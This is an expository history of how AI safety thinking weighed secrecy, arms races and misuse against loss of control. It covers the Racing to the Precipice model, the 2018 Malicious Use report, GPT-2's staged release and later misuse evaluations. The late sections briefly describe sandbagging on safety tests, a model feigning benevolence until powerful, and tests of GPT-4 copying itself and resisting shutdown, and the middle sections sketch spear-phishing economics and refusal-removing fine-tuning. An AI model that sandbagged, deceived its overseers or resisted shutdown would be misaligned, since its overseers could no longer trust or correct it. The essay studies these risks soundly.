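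Yudkowsky probably underestimated the value of computing power, since companies later made much of their progress by using far more of it. He was right about governments for a long time, as they let private companies take the lead. Either way, he expected nothing from government AI projects, so he had little reason to hide the subject from them.

A few minutes later he said that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Someone asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed and added that they weren't planning to have any windows in the basement. The audience laughed both times. These were jokes, and quoting them as a confession would be misleading.

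His colleagues did discuss secrecy seriously. MIRI (2014) published a transcript of a 2013 conversation in which Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, answered three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Muehlhauser said that people disagreed about whether they could tackle most of the AI problem in public. He said they might need better information security, because somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a general AI. Yudkowsky added that only about a tenth of the work concerned the machine's goals and the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so the published results might be useful to people who did not share those goals. Both men gave reasons to withhold technical results, much like Alexander's later objection to OpenAI's openness, but not reasons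 to avoid describing AI as a weapon.

When the conversation turned to national security, Karnofsky thought it was not hard to win powerful people's support by telling them that a technology had military implications. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and got Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky doubted that a president would today. He thought leading AI researchers might get a $100 million project if they made a fuss about needing AI to fend off terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. In his view, asteroids were the easiest danger to understand, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally AI, and governments stopped understanding somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology.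 Amodei disagreed about viruses, recalling that the American defence research agency DARPA had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

Yudkowsky's stated objection was that an appeal to national security would probably fail and, if it succeeded, might bring money for AI without any understanding of the control problem. The second concern is close to an attention hazard, though he did not call it one. Szilard's story is a stronger argument for silence than the one Yudkowsky gave. Einstein's letter helped start the project that built the atomic bomb. As Bostrom notes in *Information Hazards*, many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, a reasonable fear that turned out to be unfounded.

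In one discussion, Yudkowsky asked how an AI that worked exactly as its owner wanted could still go wrong, and Karnofsky answered that the wrong person might get hold of it. Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, any other ways?" He was making a point about whether researchers look for flaws in their own ideas, though the reply might look like evasion, and the group went on to discuss research methods. Misuse got little time that day, but the exchange is little evidence of why. Yudkowsky also imagined learning that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, had been running a secret Friendly AI project. He said this would refute his belief that nobody was working on the problem, and he did not mention what the NSA might do with the result.

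### Arms races in public

Other people connected with the Singularity Institute wrote about states competing for AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) took up a dispute about regulation. Several authors wanted rules to slow AI research, to allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. Their opponents answered that rules in one place would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

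Superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in ways that give countries reasons both to race and to slow down. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did and went on to become its military equal, whereas the second country to build a superintelligence might find that the first could stop it. That gives each country more reason to race. But unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could choose its own targets, and one that nobody can steer threatens the people who build it. Each country therefore also has a selfish reason to want everyone, including itself, to slow down.

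Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to arms races and intelligence explosions in an abstract on a public blog, which lists Shulman as a member of the institute. Two years later, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the problem into mathematics. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

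- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$.
- $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.
- $s$ is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- $e$ is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

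The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the AI. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-e$ and a disaster at 0.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

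$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu/(en)$ is greater than 1, where $n$ is the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and what matters is its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety level is $s$, the runner-up has to lower its own below $s-\Delta$. It has no reason to do so if $s-\Delta$ is at most $s(1-e)$, the value it puts on letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety level at $\Delta/e$ at most without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, which makes a close race very dangerous.

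In the remaining case each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability $x$ then chooses a safety level of $x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risks. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Importance of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
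|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, learning about their rivals usually increases the risk. With $\mu$ at 2, a team that knows it is strong can be careful, but if it also learns that a rival is almost as strong, it has to hurry. The exception is when both enmity and $\mu$ are low, as in the third row. Teams that know only their own capability then take large risks, while a team that knows it has even a small lead can be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing between teams in that situation, and more secrecy when enmity or the importance of capability is higher.

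This result concerns what teams know about each other's progress. It does not show that telling governments about superintelligence is dangerous, because every team in the model already knows what the prize is. Such an announcement would matter if it brought in more teams or made them more hostile. With $\mu$ at 2 and each team knowing its own capability, going from two teams at an enmity of 0.5 to five teams at an enmity of 1 raises the risk from 19% to 67%. (Extra teams do not always raise it. If capability matters enough and teams know only their own, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking big risks.)

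The model includes misuse only as something teams fear. It counts a tyrant's obedient machine as a success, but a team that expects its rival to behave like a tyrant has high enmity, takes fewer precautions and makes an accident more likely. So someone who thought misuse was a serious danger could still want people to talk about it less, because fear of misuse might cause a loss of control. This is probably the best strategic argument for not describing AI as a weapon. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this argument, but recommend building trust between nations, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

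The model also leaves out the main benefit of speaking up, which is that explaining the danger might make teams more careful. Real teams may not believe in the danger at all, but the model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they add when they cut corners, so a warning wouldn't tell them anything new.

Nobody treated the model as a secret. MIRI advertised the paper on its website and noted that Shulman had worked on it as a MIRI research fellow. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another group that studies advanced AI, published a paper on whether governments would take over AI development. That paper cites Sam Altman's view that governments, once they took AI seriously, would probably have more resources than any private company. A forum version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, calls AI a national-security threat and predicts that the American military would confiscate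 a leading project from Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military is already secretly ahead. It makes exceptions for a sudden, unexpected leap in AI and for developers who hid or moved to a country beyond the military's reach.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that also campaigned about the risks of superintelligence, published an open letter against autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons, a global arms race was virtually inevitable, and that cheap weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control. The letter shows that there was no general taboo on calling AI a weapon. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the signatories had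 in mind machines such as armed drones, which they thought possible within years. Someone could campaign against those and still keep quiet about a machine that might conquer the world. Shulman's work is better evidence about superintelligence.

### From race rhetoric to national security

By 2018 the worry about language had become an explicit academic argument. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* after several governments had announced that they meant to lead the world in AI. They separated three dangers. Talk of a race could make people insecure and discourage cooperation, even if nobody was racing. An actual race could lead to poor safety and to conflict. And somebody could win, which would give one group great power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to describe AI as a shared project for the common good, though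 they could hardly have argued for that change in language without discussing the race themselves.

A much more secretive proposal appeared on an internet forum in 2022. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that a method for steering a superintelligence would let its owner impose any values on the future. The author fears that most governments would impose terrible ones, and considers some of the resulting futures worse than extinction. The author therefore proposes a plan, while admitting that it sounds like a supervillain's. Campaigners would tell officials and the public that advanced AI is dangerous without explaining too precisely why, and a small group of altruistic philosophers, probably from the author's own community, would decide the future.

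This is the clearest statement of the motive that readers might suspect the founders of having, but its author was not a founder and wrote it years after their main arguments became public. Kantrowitz's suspicion of insiders who say that only they can safely know something also applies to it. Even if a small group means well, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes when they do not know what it is deciding.

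The author also dismisses arms-race models, and expects officials to ignore any careful calculation about safety. This is a fair criticism of *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams that weigh every risk correctly. But if officials will race carelessly whenever they discover the prize for themselves, it may be better to warn them of the danger first than to stay silent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, showed no such reticence in 2024. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that American laboratories should guard their secrets far more closely. By 2026 the argument was familiar enough that Hochberg (2026), a physicist writing on geopolitics, opened a paper by attributing American and Chinese investment in AI to AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

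Aschenbrenner's advice conflicts with an argument in *Information Hazards*. Bostrom supposes that a leading country can keep only about one generation of its weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, its rivals copy them faster, so both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner and the gap between them stays the same. A country that is safely ahead should then advance as slowly as it can without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner's answer is better security, which would let the leader keep more than one generation secret and use some of its lead to work on safety. The disagreement depends largely on how well a company or a government can keep secrets from a determined foreign state.

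By this time governments had noticed AI on their own, so the founders' silence could at most have delayed them. A delay would have been valuable if people had used it to learn how to control advanced systems. It would have been less useful for arms control, because governments can't negotiate limits on a technology whose importance nobody has explained to them. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence. It also considers whether the technology would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power more widely.

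In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to make use of this fear. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them, and they hope the prospect of sabotage will deter everyone from trying. A frightened team in *Racing to the Precipice* can only go faster, but a frightened state could also attack the leader's computers, so fear might slow the race down. But states can sabotage only the projects they know about, so they would have to monitor each other's progress closely. In the earlier model, that knowledge usually makes a disaster more likely, and it would here too if a state that saw a rival pulling ahead decided that racing was easier than sabotage.

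## What changed with the 2018 malicious use report and GPT-2?

In February 2018, 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. A year later OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. The report and OpenAI's decision both concerned systems far weaker than a superintelligence, so they did little to change the argument for putting the control problem first. But people who built AI now had to decide what to publish, when, and for whom.

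### A workshop in Oxford

The 2018 report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Miles Brundage, the first author, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, the second, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, several universities, a computer security firm, a defence think tank and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

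Institutes known for their work on the control problem therefore helped write the 2018 report. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned Yudkowsky in 2013, and Roman Yampolskiy, but nobody from MIRI. Eric Drexler and Stuart Armstrong attended the workshop. Its acknowledgements include Bostrom, among others, for comments or conversation, and the Future of Life Institute provided part of the funding.

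The report's focus on misuse seems compatible with the earlier worry about control, because Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. Someone could think misuse the main danger until 2023 and loss of control the main danger after that. They also argued that misuse had been neglected, since work on AI safety had concentrated on unintended harm and nobody had yet analysed malicious use comprehensively.

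*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined malicious use loosely, as anything meant to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society, and judged harm from the victim's point of view. A government's use of AI to suppress dissent counts, even if the government believes it is keeping order. The report called mass unemployment and races in which competing groups cut corners on safety real and urgent threats, but left them out because nobody involved means any harm.

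### How would AI help an attacker?

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks more widespread, enable new kinds, and make the typical attack more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

Their main example of a spreading threat is spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than sending everybody the same email, but it takes skilled labour. If each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$, it pays only when the victim is worth more than

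$$\frac{k}{p}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attack costs $50 of somebody's time and works 5% of the time. Attackers then profit only from victims who would lose more than $1,000. If software cuts the cost to five cents, that threshold falls to $1, or to $5 if the automated messages work only a fifth as often. Nearly everyone with a bank account becomes a target, and criminals who could never have written the messages themselves can now send them.

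New attacks include those that people could not carry out unaided, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a swarm, and those that exploit weaknesses in AI itself. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, though a human driver would see nothing odd.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divided attacks into digital, physical and political ones, and gave invented scenarios for each. In one physical scenario, a cleaning robot enters the car park of a German ministry at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own robots, and it follows two of them into a lift and parks beside them. The next day it cleans as usual until it recognises the finance minister's face, then approaches her and kills her with a hidden bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where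 somebody paid cash for it. Shops around Berlin sell several hundred like it every week, and the investigators have no other leads.

The killer needs only a commercial robot, face recognition and a bomb, and can be far away when the bomb goes off. The robot does exactly what the killer wants, so better control would only make the weapon more reliable. The ministry could do more to prevent the attack by checking which robots belonged to it. However, the attack kills one person and wounds some others, which a human assassin could also do. The scenario is good evidence that misuse could come early, but weak evidence on whether misuse could be as bad as a hostile superintelligence.

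In another scenario, a manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack its security robot. The attackers instead target the robot's administrator with an infected brochure about the model trains she likes.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on a link, and 62% of respondents in a survey at a hackers' conference expected criminals to use AI within a year. The report's forecasts were based on general features of the technology. AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, and it puts distance between attackers and victims.

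### From recommendations to a release policy

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find the weak points.
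- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups and the public.

These recommendations are mild, and the report says its main aim was to draw attention to the subject. Its questions about openness went further. It asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, share them only with groups that meet certain standards, or offer a capability as a central service so that customers can use it without getting a copy. These ideas differed sharply from OpenAI's founding belief that spreading AI widely was the best defence against its abuse, though three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI.

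Their precedent was the way software flaws are disclosed. Someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer and waits for a repair before announcing it. This works because the flaw can be repaired. A lab that delays releasing a program for writing propaganda can hope that readers will become more sceptical in the meantime, but there is no equivalent repair. They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

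*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* looks beyond five years in its conclusion, which cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It says powerful systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, and the damage would depend on whose goals were added. Bostrom had used the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal to explain how a machine might end up with a terrible one by mistake, while the report uses it as a reason to worry about the machine's owner.

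### GPT-2 comes out in four sizes

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue any passage a user types. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. It published the smallest in February 2019 and the others over the next nine months, a procedure it called staged release.

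| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

The final report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says OpenAI had feared fake news, emails that impersonate somebody, and abusive social media posts produced in bulk. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company wanted to learn from the small ones first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay in releasing the larger models as an attempt to make time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such systems.

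OpenAI also shared the larger versions with four research institutions. Its template contract barred partners from using the model commercially or passing it on, and called for progress reports every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Other people could build the same model. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2*, its six-month follow-up, that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

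### What did OpenAI learn by waiting?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, they chose the most readable samples. About 66% of readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the two largest versions, the figure was roughly 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

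Anyone running a large propaganda campaign would want to avoid choosing stories by hand, so the researchers repeated the test without that step. Each version of GPT-2 wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average scores for the three versions were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10.

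Each version is roughly twice the size of the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. In *GPT-2*, its post on the final release, OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to publish the largest model, since the 774-million version was already public. That reasoning is sensible for one release, but two doublings and a single news story are a poor basis for predicting the next generation. The researchers also tested the versions one after another, so some of the difference could come from who answered each survey. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible, so noticing mistakes may not protect people much.

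Detectors were more reliable in OpenAI's tests than they would have been online, because the tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, while most online posts in 2019 were written by people. OpenAI's simplest detector classified 88% of texts correctly for the smallest GPT-2 model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would get 50%. A later detector reached about 95% on the largest. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and that the detector is wrong about 5% of the machine posts and 5% of the human ones. It would correctly flag 95 machine posts but also wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

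A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful if it rarely mislabels human writing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. An existing detector called GROVER missed most of the four models' output but recognised human writing almost perfectly. If GROVER flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect the whole network.

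The fine-tuned models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of each ideology, but their output was not always good propaganda. The white supremacist model's text drifted into an attack on Christianity before returning to the ideology's usual targets. The experiment shows that someone with moderate skill could automate this kind of writing, but not that the text would recruit anybody or that extremists lacked writers.

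OpenAI also monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and only a few explicit plans. Most of the people discussing it had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement. This was a small example of the attention hazard Bostrom had described, since OpenAI's explanation of why the model might be dangerous had interested some of the people it was worried about.

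The lack of known misuse is fairly good evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2, because they tend to boast and ask for help in public. It is weak evidence about states and professional criminals, whom OpenAI thought most likely to have the means and motive but admitted it could hardly observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Staged release probably did little to stop these groups, since Solaiman and colleagues expected it to affect mainly attackers of low and middling ability.

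### Publicity, or practice for something bigger?

Within days of the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language were largely, though not exclusively, hostile to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason for withholding it was to get press attention.

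Delaying GPT-2's release certainly drew attention. Critics could add that independent researchers could not check claims about a model they did not have, and that the feared wave of fake news never came. But OpenAI had a reason to wait even without knowing that the model was dangerous. Publishing is irreversible, and a few months' delay would matter fairly little if the model turned out to be harmless.

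Another defence of the staged release was that it was useful practice even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. By November others had released larger language models, so holding back the last version no longer offered much protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release that might help the developers of more powerful models.

Some evidence from before the release supports this defence. Brundage and Jack Clark both helped write the 2018 report, which proposed risk assessment before publication, and both worked on the GPT-2 release. OpenAI also put real effort into contracts, outside research and detection, which it would hardly have needed for a publicity stunt. This is evidence of a serious purpose, though it doesn't rule out that someone at the company also welcomed the publicity.

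"Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the GROVER model, raised a more practical objection. It argued that publishing large models helps defenders, because a model that writes fake news is also the best at recognising it. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since its best detector used a different kind of model that does not generate text. If that holds generally, a laboratory can help defenders without giving attackers the generator, although attackers can also use a public detector to practise evading it.

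GPT-2 mattered to the early ranking of the control problem above misuse mainly because it had users. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was supposed to refuse a wicked request, whereas GPT-2 continued whatever text it was given, and nobody worried that it would resist being switched off.

### Harm without a villain or a malfunction

In the same week that OpenAI announced GPT-2, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the standard approach and left out too much. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on punishing culprits and fixing machines, even though the causes may go back much further.

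Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. Historians still dispute this account. If it is right, the railways made the war more likely even though the trains ran as they should and nobody misused them.

AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one country find another's submarines and missiles, the second country may fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if AI plays no part in the fighting.

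Zwetsloot and Dafoe also looked at how existing pressures make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, though commentators first blamed its poor vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

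The Uber case is less clearly structural than the nuclear one. A single manager who insisted on keeping the brake on would have saved the pedestrian, so it could also be called an accident caused by negligence. A later online argument, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, was about the same difficulty. One side held that catastrophes caused by negligence belong somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A company might therefore welcome the label. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point still holds if "structure" means one cause to look for among others and doesn't settle who is to blame.

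GPT-2 shows why they thought it mattered. One laboratory's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model the next month. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon anyone else would publish one, and it later struggled even to learn how far attempts to replicate the model had progressed.

In 2020 Allan Dafoe gave a broader account of AI governance, which he described as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. He thought people approached the subject with different pictures of AI in mind. The superintelligence picture has one machine, or a few, far cleverer than everyone else. The second, which he called the ecology picture, has many different systems interacting, some of them more like services or companies than agents. The third treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity,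 which can change wages, surveillance and the balance of military power even if no single system is especially impressive.

Dafoe took the superintelligence scenario seriously, but he thought it was only one route to a permanent catastrophe. It makes sense to concentrate work on the few groups likely to build such a machine if it might improve itself very quickly, but if the danger is spread across many systems and institutions, the field also needs economists, historians and experts on nuclear weapons.

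One reader objected that competition does not always make products less safe, since people pay extra for safe cars, and that the trouble comes when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but replied that when rivals are nearly level, each may accept more danger even to itself to keep up. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do the same.

Researchers could take an interest in misuse and structural risks and still rank the control problem first. Toby Ord, who had attended the 2017 workshop, published estimates in 2020 that put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics.

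### What became of staged release?

Later developers kept the idea of staged release but changed the stages. OpenAI had released small models first, then larger ones. A developer can also host a single model on its own computers first, where it can monitor how people use the model and shut it off, and publish the weights later. Anyone who has the weights, which are the model's parameters, can run the model privately and alter it.

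Stability AI tried a staged release in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, while serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks to years. A staged release therefore needs good security as well as patience. OpenAI had noticed the same problem in its partnerships, since each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

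*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* identifies a different weakness. If the developer decides who gets early access, researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing it. The paper proposes that a neutral board choose the researchers instead. This would make the findings more trustworthy, though the board could only advise if it had no power over the release date.

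Solaiman and colleagues had also left open in 2019 how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially once people could fine-tune them. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so tests of the original model can be misleading. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become. The Middlebury researchers had done much the same with GPT-2, fine-tuning it to produce propaganda.

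This is a better test than watching forums because it can find a danger before anyone has exploited it. But the result depends on the testers' skill and data, and the weights will still be in circulation when somebody finds a better method.

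## Why did governments and laboratories come to test for misuse?

When OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019, it could only guess how much the model might help a criminal. Before it released the far more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for dangers. OpenAI published the findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, also tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and raise the money to keep itself running, and found it ineffective at this. Testers therefore looked for signs of loss of control from the start, but loss of control was only one of the card's twelve headings.

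Over the next two years, companies and governments added thresholds, institutes and laws. They aimed most of the early safeguards at people who might misuse a model, largely for practical reasons that had little to do with whether misuse is the greater danger.

### Experts and agencies that already existed

A government worried about germ weapons can call on people who have studied them for decades. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of February 2025, announced a new criminal misuse team within the government's AI institute. The team would work with the Home Office, while the wider institute would draw on the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers had also just announced a law against owning AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse. In 2023, by contrast,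 no ministry was responsible for machines that escape their owners' control, and nobody had experience of one.

OpenAI also used existing expertise. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. It describes the worst biological threats by comparing them with the class of germs that the US Centers for Disease Control lists as most dangerous.

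But experts and laws were not enough to make a danger a top priority for OpenAI. Nuclear weapons have more of both than almost any other danger, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved them from the categories it tracks most closely to a secondary list for research. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so the company could not fully study the risk. It also noted that building a bomb takes fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

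### What can testers measure?

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- Testers can measure the abilities that would lead to it.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could do the same thing with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
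- The harm is immediate, or nobody can prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". OpenAI put a model's ability to spread copies of itself and resist shutdown on a research list because it thought nobody had yet worked out well enough how this would lead to disaster. This is good evidence that ease of study helped decide which dangers got the strictest treatment. That treatment did not always go to misuse, however. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which includes political propaganda, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

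Misuse is easier to measure partly because the tester can ask the model for help. A misuse evaluation tests how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. The key measure is uplift, the added success a person gains from an AI over other available tools. If 5% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 8% succeed when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points.

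To test whether a model could help with biological weapons, OpenAI's testers ask it about each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release, including how to fix laboratory problems. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. A good answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but a bad answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because somebody may later find a better way to draw the knowledge out. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

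A test for loss of control has to find out what a model will do when nobody has asked it to do harm. If it misbehaves with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that misbehaves on three tasks in every thousand has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If people gave it ten million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 30,000 times a day. More tests would reduce the uncertainty, but only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that a machine with the wrong goals might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful.

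This problem can also make tests for misuse unreliable. OpenAI's research list includes sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a safety test than it would in real use. If a model sandbags on questions about viruses, testers will conclude that it is safe to sell. Testing very capable models for misuse therefore depends on solving part of the control problem.

### Companies with millions of customers

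OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported about 100 million weekly users a year later. Companies offering chatbots like this had to expect that some of their customers would be criminals, whereas Yudkowsky's early account of Friendly AI focused on developers and the AI they built, and hardly considered customers.

Release was a natural time to test a model for misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, unless they steal it. OpenAI built much of its testing procedure around release. Once a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have suitable safeguards ready before release. To guard against malicious users, it can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, or restrict access to people it trusts.

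OpenAI has a separate set of safeguards against a misaligned model, such as limiting what the model can reach and having people or other AI systems check its actions. Checking these safeguards only at release may be too late, since a model can do harm while its makers are still training it. OpenAI recognised this problem in 2025 and required safeguards during development for models at a higher level, called Critical, but had not yet decided what those safeguards should be.

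### Three months in 2023

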